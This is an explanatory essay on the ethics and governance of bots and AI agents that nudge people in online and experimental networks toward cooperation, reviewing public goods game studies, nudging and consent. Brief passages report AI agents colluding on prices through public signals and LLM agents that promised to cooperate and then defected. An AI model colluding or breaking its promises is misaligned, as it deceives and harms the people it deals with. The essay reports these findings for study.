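# The ethics and governance of AI agents that promote prosocial behaviour in social networks

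## What these agents are and what they do

Some computer programs join groups of people to make the members treat one another better. Such a program might run an account in an online forum, post in a neighbourhood group chat or play alongside people in an experimental game. Researchers have found that even very simple programs can raise cooperation in a group. The ethics and governance of these programs concern when someone may use them on other people, and on what terms.

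### Basic terms

An *agent* here is a computer program that acts as a participant in a network of people. Many researchers call it a "bot". The *members* are the people in the network, including those the agent never contacts. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the agent into the network and can withdraw it.

*Prosocial behaviour* is action that benefits other people or the group, often at some sacrifice to the person acting. Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018), in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, give the examples of donating blood, offering one's seat on the bus and helping a co-worker. They include the sacrifice in their definition, while *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) leaves it out and counts any social behaviour that benefits others or society. The sacrifice matters because when an agent makes people more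 generous, the network's members give something up and the deployer usually does not.

A *social norm* is a shared expectation about how members of a group behave and ought to behave. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm on condition that enough others seem to follow it too. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a social norm, because people would do it whatever they expected others to do. Taking turns to speak in a meeting is a norm, since a person who expects everyone else to interrupt will probably start interrupting. People enforce norms informally, if at all, through gossip, open censure or ostracism (cutting ties with the offender). Bicchieri also warns that many norms do no good and are hard to remove once established.

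A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their cost. For example, a canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level, but not when it bans crisps, because a ban removes an option. Philosophers disagree about when a nudge becomes manipulation.

### The public goods game

Most experiments in this field use some version of the public goods game, in which each player gains by withholding a contribution but all do better if everyone contributes. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran a version online with groups of 16 people. Each person started with $1.00 and had ties to some of the others, their "neighbours". The game lasted 30 rounds, though the players did not know when it would end.

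In every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. A *cooperator* paid $0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gained $0.10. A *defector* paid nothing and gave nothing. The choice applied to all of a player's neighbours, so players could not favour one over another.

Suppose a player has *k* neighbours, of whom *c* cooperate. The player receives $0.10 × *c* either way. Cooperating costs a further $0.05 × *k*, and defecting costs nothing. With five neighbours the earnings for one round come out like this:

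| Neighbours who cooperate | Player cooperates | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $0.05 | $0.30 |
| 0 | −$0.25 | $0.00 |

In every row the defector earns $0.25 more, so a player who cares only about this round's money should defect, whatever the neighbours do. The dilemma is that if everyone reasons that way, everyone earns nothing, when they could each have had $0.25. A lone defector keeps an extra $0.25, but each of the five neighbours misses out on $0.10, so together they miss out on $0.50.

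Playing many rounds slightly weakens the incentive to defect, because neighbours see what a player did and may respond in kind. Even so, cooperation in such groups usually declines over time.

Shirado and Christakis sometimes let players make or break ties, which also affects what they earn. A cooperator who drops a defecting neighbour saves $0.05 a round and gives up nothing, while the defector loses $0.10. Two cooperators who form a new tie each gain $0.05 a round. So an agent can change how much people gain from cooperating by affecting who is connected to whom, without changing the rules of the game.

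The game's rules fix what counts as a contribution and how much good it does. This is a drastic simplification, because members of a real forum can argue about both.

### Four jobs an agent can do

The simplest role for these agents is to take part and set an example. On a language-learning forum, an agent might answer beginners' questions promptly and politely in the hope that other members will do the same. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tried an early version of this by placing artificial players in a public goods game, some contributing everything and others nothing. Agents that take part can also help without setting a good example. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, had groups solve a puzzle in which neighbours had to end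 up with different colours, and added three agents to some of the 20-place networks. Agents were useful when they held central positions and occasionally picked a colour at random, which helped move groups out of poor arrangements. With these agents, the median group finished 55.6% faster. Everyone in the puzzle had the same goal, so the result concerns coordination rather than sacrifice.

An agent can also suggest whom to connect with. In an app for the residents of a large building, it might introduce a newcomer to a neighbour who often lends tools. The agents in the 2020 experiment offered players the chance to make or break a tie with another person, and players were free to ignore the offer. Christakis's laboratory at Yale, the Human Nature Lab, now describes a "social assistant" that introduces people to each other. On its fundraising page, *Using Bots to Enhance Human Cooperation*,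 the lab says it hopes such work could help connect lonely elderly people and reduce hatred online, among other uses, and asks donors to pay for the experiments.

Most people have probably already seen an agent send messages or reminders about norms. A forum might show a short note about civility to someone who is about to post an angry reply. The wording can matter a good deal. Bicchieri describes beach posters in Italy that ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals speak of "our" environment, apparently because their designers expected different words to persuade different publics. A message can also correct a mistake about what other people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An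 agent that corrected this guess might change what the landlords did without changing anybody's values.

Finally, an agent can sanction norm-breakers by rebuking or penalising them. In an online game's chat, it might mute a player for ten minutes for insulting a team-mate.

In practice these jobs overlap. The agents in the 2020 experiment only suggested that people cut ties with defectors, and the human players did the cutting. But the defector still lost the income from that tie, and Shirado and Christakis call the process a form of "decentralized ostracism". A deployer who describes an agent as only making recommendations may therefore be running a system of punishment.

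### Who deploys them

Researchers are the best-documented deployers of these agents. For example, the NOMIS Foundation's *Using Social AI to Modify Collective Behavior in Realistic Networks* describes a project that Christakis's group ran from 2019 to 2023 on where to place simple agents in a network and how to program them. The players in the 2020 experiment had consented to take part, and a Yale committee had approved the study.

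Outside the laboratory, the obvious candidates to deploy these agents are platforms, the volunteer moderators of particular communities, and public bodies that want to encourage something, such as vaccination or recycling. A platform can change what every member sees, whereas a volunteer moderator has only the tools that the platform provides. A public body may have no control over the network and have to act through an ordinary account. In all three cases, the network's members joined for some purpose other than taking part in an experiment.

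People who deploy prosocial agents are not the only ones who use these methods with good intentions. *Botifesto* (Woolley, boyd and colleagues, 2016) reported that both government employees and opposition activists in Mexico had used bots to try to sway public opinion. It also raised the possibility of bots as "speed-bumps" that steer people towards socially beneficial behaviour, and admitted that this makes it harder to write a rule against bots that interfere with people's decisions.

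### Where the idea came from

These agents depend on people responding socially to machines. Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people do so in a 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, whose title became the name for the claim. In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, a computer tutored students and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on that same computer gave it higher marks than students who used an identical machine in another room, as if they were being polite to it.

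Two years later, *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) examined influence rather than politeness. In the study, 56 students ranked 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, compared notes with a computer, and then gave a final ranking. Students who expected to share a single evaluation with the computer saw it as a teammate and shifted their rankings further towards its suggestions. Assigning the student and computer to the same "blue team" had no such effect. The result was encouraging for anyone hoping to influence a group through a machine, since a sense of shared fate was enough to increase the computer's influence.

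How much of this still holds is unclear. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found no difference between the two groups. Heyselaar suspects that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. There are other possible explanations. For example, students today may assume that the two computers are connected anyway. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* suggests, however, that the effect should apply to chatbots, which are still new and give much stronger social cues than a desktop computer did. A meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), found that people behave less prosocially towards artificial partners than towards human ones. Part of this is the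 *machine penalty*, the tendency to cooperate less with a partner believed to be a machine.

In *Socialbots* (2012), Hwang, Pearce and Nanis considered how bots could affect whole networks. They suggested that swarms of bots could reconnect feuding groups and encourage people to vote, but recognised that the same bots could break communities apart, and that bots posing as humans raised questions of deception. They also describe a 2011 contest in which teams built bots to attract attention from 500 Twitter users. The winner, "James M. Titus", posted cat pictures and answered people with stock phrases such as "right on baby!", after a delay of a few hours to make the oddness less noticeable. A rival team set up an account to warn people that James behaved like a bot, but James gained more points from this than he lost, because so many people wrote to ask him if it was true.

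In 2018, Paiva, Santos and Santos turned these scattered ideas into a research programme called "Pro-social Computing". They argued that a minority of designed agents might tip a large population into cooperating, for instance by making people's actions more visible, advertising reputations or indirectly enforcing norms. The problems they gave as examples included bystanders who watch cyberbullying and do nothing. They also predicted that prosocial agents would have to compete with agents built for selfish ends, with each side adapting to the other. The paper sets out a vision and open questions but reports no experiment.

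### From scripts to conversation

The agents of that period were scripts, and the Yale researchers called theirs "dumb AI". One version in the 2020 experiment followed three rules. If a member had just defected, the agent dropped its tie to that member and connected to a cooperator instead. If the member had cooperated but had a defecting neighbour, the agent offered the member a chance to cut that tie. If all the member's neighbours were cooperating, the agent offered to introduce the member to another cooperator. A reviewer could learn every kind of move the agent would make by reading these rules.

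An agent built on a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can hold a conversation, remember what a member said last week and choose its arguments to suit that person. The scripts adapted only to whether people had cooperated. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) points out that fluent language can make such systems appear intentional or socially aware, but does not establish that they understand anything.

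Using a language model probably makes the agents more effective and certainly makes them harder to review, since nobody can read everything the model might say to a member. Shirado and Christakis thought the simplicity of their agents might be an advantage, because people could understand what the agents were doing. It is also doubtful how far the older results carry over, because an experiment with a script that offers to cut a tie is weak evidence about a program that can persuade someone to cut it.

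### What a deployment requires someone to decide

The owner of the residents' app might want to add an agent that introduces helpful neighbours to each other and reminds people to return what they borrow. The owner first needs some reason to think the agent will change behaviour in that building, and has to settle whose interests it serves and whose idea of a good neighbour it promotes. Another question is whether it influences people acceptably or manipulates them. Somebody must decide who has to consent, given that the agent will also affect residents who never open the app, and what to tell everyone about its presence and purpose. If the agent may rebuke people who keep a borrowed ladder, or steer others away from them, it needs limits, and the people it penalises need a way to object. The owner has to keep checking for harm that might take months to show, such as neighbours who stop helping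 unless prompted. Someone also has to answer for what the agent does and be able to switch it off. The owner, or whoever reviews the plan, can judge whether to deploy the agent only once all of this is settled.

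## Finding out whether the agent changes behaviour

The owner of the residents' app is about to ask people to put up with an agent that steers how they treat one another. Some residents will lose by it: one who lends tools will probably end up lending more, and one who doesn't return borrowed ladders may find that the neighbours stop answering. Only a benefit to the residents could justify these losses, and an agent that has no effect brings none. So the owner needs some evidence that the agent works before asking anyone to accept the risk.

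Researchers have tried quite a few designs on groups of people, and several that sound sensible had no effect, so sounding plausible is weak evidence that a design will work.

### Three rules for suggesting ties

The most complete test so far is the 2020 experiment by Shirado and Christakis. They recruited 1,024 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and divided them into 64 groups of 16. Each group played the 30-round public goods game under one of eight conditions, with eight groups in each.

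At the start, about 30% of possible ties between people existed. After every round, players saw what their neighbours had done. The software then picked 5% of all pairs, six on average, and let one person in each pair make or break the tie between them. This happened in every condition, with or without agents.

In most of the conditions with agents, 16 agents joined the group, each with a tie to a different person. Three versions of the agent cooperated in every round and also gave their person an extra chance to change a tie with another human player. They differed only in how they picked that other player:

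- One version picked at random.
- Another offered a new tie to someone who had just cooperated.
- The last offered the chance to cut a tie with a neighbour who had just defected.

All three added the same number of chances, so any difference between them comes from whom the agent picked. The researchers did not tell the players that some of their neighbours were programs.

| What the agents offered | Cooperating in first round | Cooperating in last round |
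|---|---|---|
| No agents | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Ties picked at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Introductions to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Chances to drop defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The groups started at different levels by chance, but this does not explain the result. The groups that could drop defectors started about 5 points below the groups without agents and finished 43 points above them.

The row for introductions shows a fall in cooperation, but cooperation fell almost as far in the groups without agents. In the regression that Shirado and Christakis report, the odds that a player would cooperate fell by 13.5% a round without agents and by about 12% a round with introductions. The friendly agent therefore made little difference, whereas the agent that picked at random made the same number of offers and kept cooperation steady.

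Two further conditions tested agents that played the game but never suggested anything. One kind always cooperated. The other played *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying its person's previous move. Neither made a material difference, and the odds of cooperating again fell by about 12% a round. This gives less reason to hope that an agent can improve a forum by setting a good example.

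To find out why dropping defectors worked when meeting cooperators did not, Shirado and Christakis looked at the conditions under which players cooperated. Players cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours, and more when a larger number of their neighbours cooperated. Losing a defector leaves a player with fewer neighbours and just as many cooperators. Gaining a cooperator increases both numbers, and the two effects roughly cancel. Defectors could also use introductions to attach themselves to cooperators, because in this game one player could form a tie without the other's agreement. An app in which both people have to accept an introduction might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

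The groups that dropped defectors had fewer ties in the early rounds, but by the last round they were about as well connected as the groups without agents. Cooperators in these groups clustered together and gradually came to earn more than defectors, which happened in none of the other conditions with 16 agents. These results don't show whether the arrangement is fair to the people who were dropped.

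### One agent, and agents that people knew about

Sixteen agents is a lot for 16 people, even if each agent has only one tie. So Shirado and Christakis also put a single agent with five ties into each of eight groups. This agent used the mixed rule, which dealt with defectors first and offered introductions only to people whose neighbours were all cooperating. Cooperation again held up far better than in the groups without agents.

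By the later rounds, more than half of this agent's interventions were introductions, which had achieved nothing when agents used them from the beginning. Introductions seem to help once defectors have few ties left to exploit. A deployer who copies only the introductions, the most pleasant part of a successful agent, may therefore get no benefit. The agent also drifted to the edge of the network as the game went on, and people kept cooperating mostly by themselves. That is encouraging, but nobody removed the agent to see whether they would continue without it.

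In the last condition, players knew which neighbours were agents and which offers came from them. These agents offered players chances to drop defectors, and they worked about as well as the hidden ones. This weakens the ethical case for hiding agents on the grounds that they would not work otherwise. However, the comparison covered one rule and had only eight groups on each side, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Disclosure may also reduce the effect of this kind of agent less than most. The agent was pointing out a human defector, and the player could check the claim on the screen, so the machine penalty may matter less here than for an agent that asks for a favour itself.

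The 2017 study by Shirado and Christakis, on the colouring puzzle, had a similar result on disclosure. A further 340 people who knew there were agents in the network finished about as quickly as people who had not known. The main experiment had 4,000 people in 230 networks, but its result is less solid than the headline figure of a 55.6% faster median suggests. The researchers tried nine combinations of position and randomness, and only networks with central agents that made 10% of their choices at random clearly beat those without agents (p = 0.015). If the agents had no effect, at least one of nine independent tests would give a result that strong about 13% of the time. An overall test did find differences among the conditions, so there is probably a real effect. Agents that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network.

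In the puzzle, the helpful agents changed how people played with each other, including when neither player was linked to an agent. Such spillover effects matter for any deployment because they make an agent harder to test and harder to consent to.

### Why a good example is not enough

A simple model helps to explain why agents that always cooperate had so little effect. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) used a version of the game in which a player and *k* neighbours each decide whether to put $1 into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by *r* and divides it equally among all *k* + 1 players, whether or not they paid in.

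Suppose *C* of the neighbours contribute. The player's earnings are then:

- r(C + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 for contributing
- rC/(k + 1) for withholding

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves r/(k + 1) − 1, so a player gains by contributing only if *r* is greater than *k* + 1. The number of neighbours who contribute, *C*, cancels out because it affects the player's payoff equally under either choice.

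This is why agents forced to cooperate do not change players' behaviour in the model. With *r* = 3, a player whose four neighbours are all agents that always contribute gets $2.00 for contributing and $2.40 for withholding. If none of the neighbours contributes, the player loses $0.40 by contributing and gets nothing for withholding. Withholding is better by $0.40 in both cases, so the agents make the player richer without giving the player a reason to contribute.

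Now suppose that a share ρ of the neighbours are agents that copy the player. If the player contributes, so do ρk agents. If the player withholds, they withhold as well. The remaining neighbours do whatever they would have done anyway, and (1 − ρ)C of them contribute. The earnings become:

- r[(1 − ρ)C + ρk + 1]/(k + 1) − 1 for contributing
- r(1 − ρ)C/(k + 1) for withholding

The terms with *C* cancel again, and contributing pays when r(ρk + 1)/(k + 1) is at least 1. Rearranged, this is Hintze and Adami's result:

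r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

(The inequality from which they derive it in the preprint lacks an *r* on the right-hand side. This must be a slip, since the result follows only if the *r* is there.)

With four neighbours, the return needed for cooperation to pay falls quickly:

| Share of copying agents (ρ) | Copying agents among four neighbours | Lowest *r* at which contributing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
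| 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

The case of *r* = 3 shows where the 2.5 comes from. Without agents, a player who puts in $1 adds $3 to the pot and gets a fifth of it back, which is $0.60. With one copying agent, the player and the agent together put in $2 and add $6, so the player gets back $1.20, a profit of $0.20.

Hintze and Adami checked the algebra with a simulation of 1,024 players over 10,000 generations, in which higher-earning strategies spread and the others died out. When they also let players decide what the agents did, the players evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute.

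No people took part in the simulations. The simulated players were as greedy as before, but cooperating had become the self-interested choice. Kish (2026) announced the paper's publication in *npj Complexity* for Michigan State University in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, whose subtitle claims that AI agents "override natural human greed".

The model also does not account for who would fund the agents' contributions. A copying agent has to contribute real money or effort each time its player does, so in practice it would work like a charity's matched-giving scheme. Hintze and Adami assume that the agents observe and copy perfectly. In a real network, an agent has many neighbours who behave differently from one another, so it is not obvious which of them it should copy.

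Tit-for-tat agents also copy people, but they failed in the 2020 experiment. The two results are consistent given how many neighbours each player had. Players in the 2020 experiment began with about 5.4 neighbours, one of whom was an agent. Cooperating with all of them cost a player about $0.27, and the agent's copied cooperation returned $0.10 a round later. For the return to cover the cost, half of a player's neighbours would have had to be copying agents.

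Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, reached a similar conclusion for larger networks with fixed ties, again on paper and in simulation. If cooperating costs *c* and gives a neighbour *b*, and everyone has *k* neighbours, then agents resembling tit-for-tat favour cooperation in the long run only if they fill more than this share of the places:

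((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)

With the 2020 costs and five neighbours each, that comes to 37.5%. Few communities would tolerate this many agents. Adding agents helps only up to a point, because too many of them keep human cooperators apart and stop them from forming clusters. In Fu and colleagues' main simulated example, cooperation peaked when agents held 40% to 50% of the places. The single agent in the 2020 experiment did remarkably well by comparison, presumably because it could change who was connected to whom and did not have to rely on its own contributions.

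An agent with a fixed strategy may still help. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) describes a model in which people help those with good reputations, but someone who refuses to help a cheat may look like a cheat too. In this model, a few interactions with one agent that never changes its strategy are enough to make justified refusals widely recognised, and cooperation increases. The effect of such an agent therefore depends on whether people care only about their earnings or also about how others judge them. In most real communities people care about both, and a deployer cannot tell from the models which will matter more.

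### Learned suggestions

Shirado and Christakis wrote their rules by hand, but in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) used a neural network that learned its own. Their program, which they call a social planner, saw the whole social network and everyone's latest choice, then recommended ties to make or break. It was not a player and had no ties itself. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained it by trial and error on simulated players fitted to the behaviour of real ones, then tested it on groups of 16 people playing for money. The costs and benefits were the same as in the 2020 study, but the game lasted 15 rounds.

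Across the conditions, 69.5% of people cooperated at the start. By the end, this had fallen to 42.8% with fixed ties and 57.0% with random recommendations, but had risen to 77.7% with the learned planner.

McKee and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule, based on the 2020 experiment, that separated defectors from cooperators and then connected cooperators to each other. Cooperation fell to 61.2% under this rule. That was still much higher than with fixed ties, but Shirado and Christakis had found a rise of 19 points. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the length of the game and how much information the program had, so this is not strictly a failed replication. But it suggests that a deployer should not expect to reproduce the 79.4%.

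The learned planner nearly always recommended ties between cooperators and nearly always recommended breaking ties between defectors. Early in the game, it often recommended connecting a defector to cooperators, and it became more protective of cooperators only later. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperative. They continued to earn more than cooperators, so the usual explanation, that people start cooperating because defection stops being profitable, is incomplete here. McKee and colleagues suspect that fairness and conformity played a part.

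Neural networks are hard to interpret, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated what the planner seemed to be doing, using only the players' last choices and the round number. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the planner. The researchers also ruled out that the planner succeeded just by creating a lot of ties. Cooperation declined under a version that matched the planner's number of ties but ignored who was cooperating, and collapsed under one that added as many ties as possible.

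This is probably the most useful result in the field for a deployer, because it provides a rule that is short enough for a reviewer to read and does not work by cutting people off. Anyone who proposes an agent that isolates defectors now has to justify not using this gentler rule. However, the gentler rule requires a view of the whole network, which a platform has but a volunteer moderator usually lacks.

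### Agents that talk

Almost everything so far concerns programs that cannot hold a conversation. The evidence on language models in groups is recent, and it is mixed.

The most relevant trial, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed by text chat how to divide real donations between charities. In the larger study, with 675 people, some groups had a language model as facilitator, using one of several strategies, and others had none. The facilitators did not significantly improve the measured group outcome. The task involved deliberation more than sacrifice, so this does not settle whether such an agent could make people more generous. But a polite group of three dividing charity money is a fairly easy setting for a facilitator, and a deployer who expects better results in a quarrelsome forum should explain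 why.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested whether people will cooperate with a language model as a partner. In the study, 1,152 people played social dilemmas in which the players could talk first. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas, and only the fair ones drew as much cooperation as human partners did. Being nice all the time was again not the best way to get others to cooperate. But the fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then didn't, as human players do. A residents' association might reasonably refuse to run an agent that breaks promises, even if it increases cooperation.

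These figures describe how people treat the agent, not how they treat each other. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) came a little closer to measuring the latter in *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, which used a repeated public goods game for three people and one bot. They told some groups that the bot was human, and concluded that behaviour rather than identity drives cooperation. If that holds up, a deployer should lose little by labelling the agent honestly. But like the 2020 result for identified agents, this finding comes from a short game with clear rules.

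### Agents on a real platform

The best-known field test of such agents is also the clearest case of measuring the wrong thing. For *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 Twitter accounts that seemed to belong to people living around San Francisco, and gathered about 25,000 followers. In late 2014 the accounts promoted new hashtags together. One encouraged people to get a flu shot and another to high-five a stranger. Others were just for fun, such as one for putting a celebrity's face on a turkey, and one spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in town.

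Researchers studying how messages spread found that people became more likely to repeat a hashtag after seeing it from several different accounts. A model based on the number of sources fitted the data better than one that counts every exposure separately. This result is useful but slightly alarming, because it means deployers who run many accounts have an advantage over those who run one.

Retweets are not evidence of prosocial behaviour. In *Twitter Bots for Good* (Dawson), Emilio Ferrara, one of the researchers, says that bots can "trigger or foster good behaviors", but his team recorded retweets. The team did not check whether anyone had a flu shot, and it had no comparison group of similar users whom the bots left alone. A person can retweet a message about vaccination because they have already been vaccinated. There are other field trials of messages, including one in Nigeria, but a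 deployer should check what each trial measured before relying on it.

### What the games leave out

Laboratory games are good at showing what caused what. They manage this by removing most of what makes a community difficult.

Shirado and Christakis list some of the omissions themselves. Their players had to treat all neighbours alike and knew only each other's made-up names and recent choices. The agents had perfect information about who had defected. In a block of flats, the agent would have to work out whether someone who didn't return a ladder was selfish, ill or away for the week. Mistakes about this might do more harm than the rule does good, and none of these experiments measured them.

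The players were also unusual. They had agreed to be in an experiment, passed a test on the rules and expected to be paid. In the 2020 study, they earned an average bonus of $9.50. About a quarter of the people McKee and colleagues recruited failed the test and never played. A session took less than half an hour. Players had no shared past and would never meet again, and they lost a few cents if a neighbour dropped them. In a real network, people can quarrel with the agent, learn to exploit it or leave, and the results will omit those who leave unless someone counts them.

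The 2020 paper defends the games by citing research in which people's choices in such games correlated with their behaviour in a real situation. The results therefore probably have some bearing on real generosity. It is harder to argue that the size of an effect carries over, or that a rule for one kind of problem will suit another. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of mixed groups of people and machines, notes that a claim well established for one task may be untested for another.

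### How large a pilot has to be

A deployer who is serious about finding out whether the agent changes behaviour will want to run a pilot, and the most likely mistake is to count people instead of groups.

Members of a group influence one another. If two of them start defecting, others follow, so 16 people in one group tell a researcher less than 16 people in 16 separate groups. Statisticians describe this with the *within-group correlation*, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all behave identically. With groups of *m* people, the number of independent people that a sample is worth is:

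total people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation is 0.1, which is modest for people who spend 30 rounds reacting to each other, the divisor for groups of 16 is 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5. The 1,024 people in the 2020 experiment provide as much information as about 410 independent people, and the 128 people in any one condition as much as about 51. With a correlation of 0.3, the whole experiment is equivalent to only about 186 independent people. This doesn't undermine the main result, because Shirado and Christakis allowed for groups in their analysis and the effect was very large. But a real deployment will probably have a much smaller effect, and detecting it would require many more groups.

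Making the groups bigger hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, no group can give more information than 10 independent people would. A forum with 10,000 members that switches on an agent and watches what happens therefore has an effective sample of about 10. If a housing company can include 2,000 residents in a pilot, 40 buildings with 50 residents each give as much information as about 340 independent people, while 80 buildings with 25 each give as much as about 590.

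The company should also choose at random which buildings get the agent. Splitting the residents within each building would not work, because the agent's effects would spill over to neighbours without it and blur the comparison. It would be worth giving some buildings an agent that makes random introductions, since in 2020 random suggestions alone stopped the decline. The company should decide in advance to count the outcome it cares about, such as ladders returned, and not how many people liked the reminder.

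The owner of an app for a single building can do none of this. Comparing the months before and after the agent was introduced would not separate its effect from that of the weather, a new caretaker or one helpful family moving in. The owner has to rely on trials in similar buildings, if there are any. Without them, an honest owner would tell the residents that nobody knows whether the agent will help. That uncertainty is a reason to start with an agent that can do very little harm.

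## Deciding whose interests and which norm the agent serves

Even if the agent works and residents lend and return more than they used to, the owner still has to ask who gains. Hintze and Adami, whose simulated agents copied the players around them, admit that such agents raise questions of manipulation and consent. But they add that promoting cooperation is "in the interest of all" and so might be easily accepted.

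In the model, this is true if nobody would cooperate otherwise. But real communities rarely start with no cooperation, and a player who withheld while everyone else contributed is worse off once they start contributing.

Few people will feel sorry for a free rider who loses out, but members who haven't taken advantage of anyone can lose too. The agent might persuade five residents to pay $10 a month each towards a courtyard garden. Four use the garden and each value it at $20 a month. The fifth works nights, sleeps through the day and values the view at perhaps $2 a month.

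| | Pays | Gets | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who use the garden | $10 | $20 | +$10 |
| The night worker | $10 | $2 | −$8 |
| All five together | $50 | $82 | +$32 |

The average resident is $6.40 better off, so a pilot that measured only the average would count this as a success. If the four each gave the night worker $2, she would break even and they would each still be $8 ahead. Economists have long argued about whether it is enough that the winners could compensate the losers. It matters a good deal to the night worker whether they actually do, and an agent that only encourages contributions won't arrange that compensation.

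The model also includes no one outside the group. Firms in a price cartel cooperate, since each could gain by undercutting the others but holds back for the group's sake. Their customers pay higher prices as a result. Members of an online mob also cooperate well, and give up their own time to do it. AI agents can collude too, as they did in the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the research, explains that the agents colluded on prices by reading public signals, without communicating directly.

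Hintze and Adami themselves give a milder example. They imagine a company whose self-driving cars politely let other drivers merge, then point out that the company might make its cars especially polite to cars of the same brand. Drivers of other brands would presumably wait longer.

Even without outsiders, people may not agree on the norm. A rule about keeping quiet in the evening is much harder for a family with a baby to follow than for a retired couple. A civility rule on a forum protects newcomers from abuse but can also make it harder to say that a moderator has behaved badly.

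Members may also agree on a norm but disagree about how to treat people who break it. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) modelled a population in which people imitate one another, and compared agents that help everyone with agents that help only cooperators. If helping costs $0.05 and is worth $0.10 to the recipient, as in Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment, a defector who meets an agent that helps everyone gets $0.10, while a cooperator gets $0.05 after paying the cost. With an agent that helps only cooperators, the cooperator still gets $0.05 but the defector gets nothing. The selective agent therefore gives people a better financial reason to cooperate.

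Yet the generous agents produced more cooperation when people paid little attention to earnings when choosing whom to copy, because these agents gave them more examples of cooperation. The selective agents did better when people paid close attention to earnings. The advantage of generosity depends on people copying the agents, and in the 2020 experiment agents that simply cooperated made no material difference. So the model only weakly supports the generous agent, but it does mean that the owner can't assume the selective one will work better. Whether to help a neighbour who never helps anyone is a moral question anyway, and the residents will probably disagree about it.

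### For their own good, or for other people's

*A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) separates *pro-self* nudges, which benefit the person nudged, from *pro-social* ones, which benefit others. Enrolling workers in a pension unless they decline is pro-self, while registering everyone as an organ donor unless they decline is pro-social, since the donor doesn't benefit. The review adds a commercial kind that benefits both a shop and its customer. *Nudging in the time of coronavirus?* points out that a pro-social nudge may conflict with the private welfare of the person nudged.

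The usual objection to pro-self nudges is that they are paternalistic, because they replace a person's own judgement of what is good for them with the deployer's. Borenstein and Arkin's *Robotic Nudges* distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. Weak paternalism protects people from a choice they would not have made if they had been better informed or had been thinking more clearly. Strong paternalism overrides a choice they meant to make, as a motorcycle helmet law does. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging, regard it as weak paternalism because people can still choose otherwise.

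This defence requires the deployer to know what the person would have chosen. An employer can be fairly confident that few workers want to miss out on free pension contributions. But an agent that introduces a solitary resident to the neighbours may be helping someone who is lonely or bothering someone who likes to be alone, and its deployer may have no way to tell which.

Prosocial agents mostly steer people for the benefit of others, so they need a defence other than the good of the person being steered. Borenstein and Arkin say that encouraging people to treat others better goes beyond paternalism. They imagine a robot that taps a parent who is busy working to point out that a child has been watching television alone for hours. This may benefit the child but make the parent feel accused of bad parenting.

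The natural defence is John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force people to act against their will only to prevent harm to others. If force is allowable in such cases, a reminder surely is too. This defence works well when a resident keeps borrowed ladders, because the owners are worse off, but less well when a resident never lends anything. Refusing a favour is not usually a harm, and much prosocial behaviour consists of favours. Mill did think that society could compel some positive acts, such as giving evidence in court or saving a life, but lending a drill is hardly comparable to these.

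The main objection to nudging people for the sake of others comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. An agent that catches a resident in a generous mood and gets him to babysit for two hours has arguably used him as a tool for someone else's benefit. But Kant's principle, because of the word "merely", allows people to use each other as means in some cases. Someone who buys bread uses the baker as a means, which is fine as long as the baker has his own reasons for selling it. So the objection is weak if the resident knows what the agent is for and wants such a scheme himself, perhaps because the neighbours babysit for him too.

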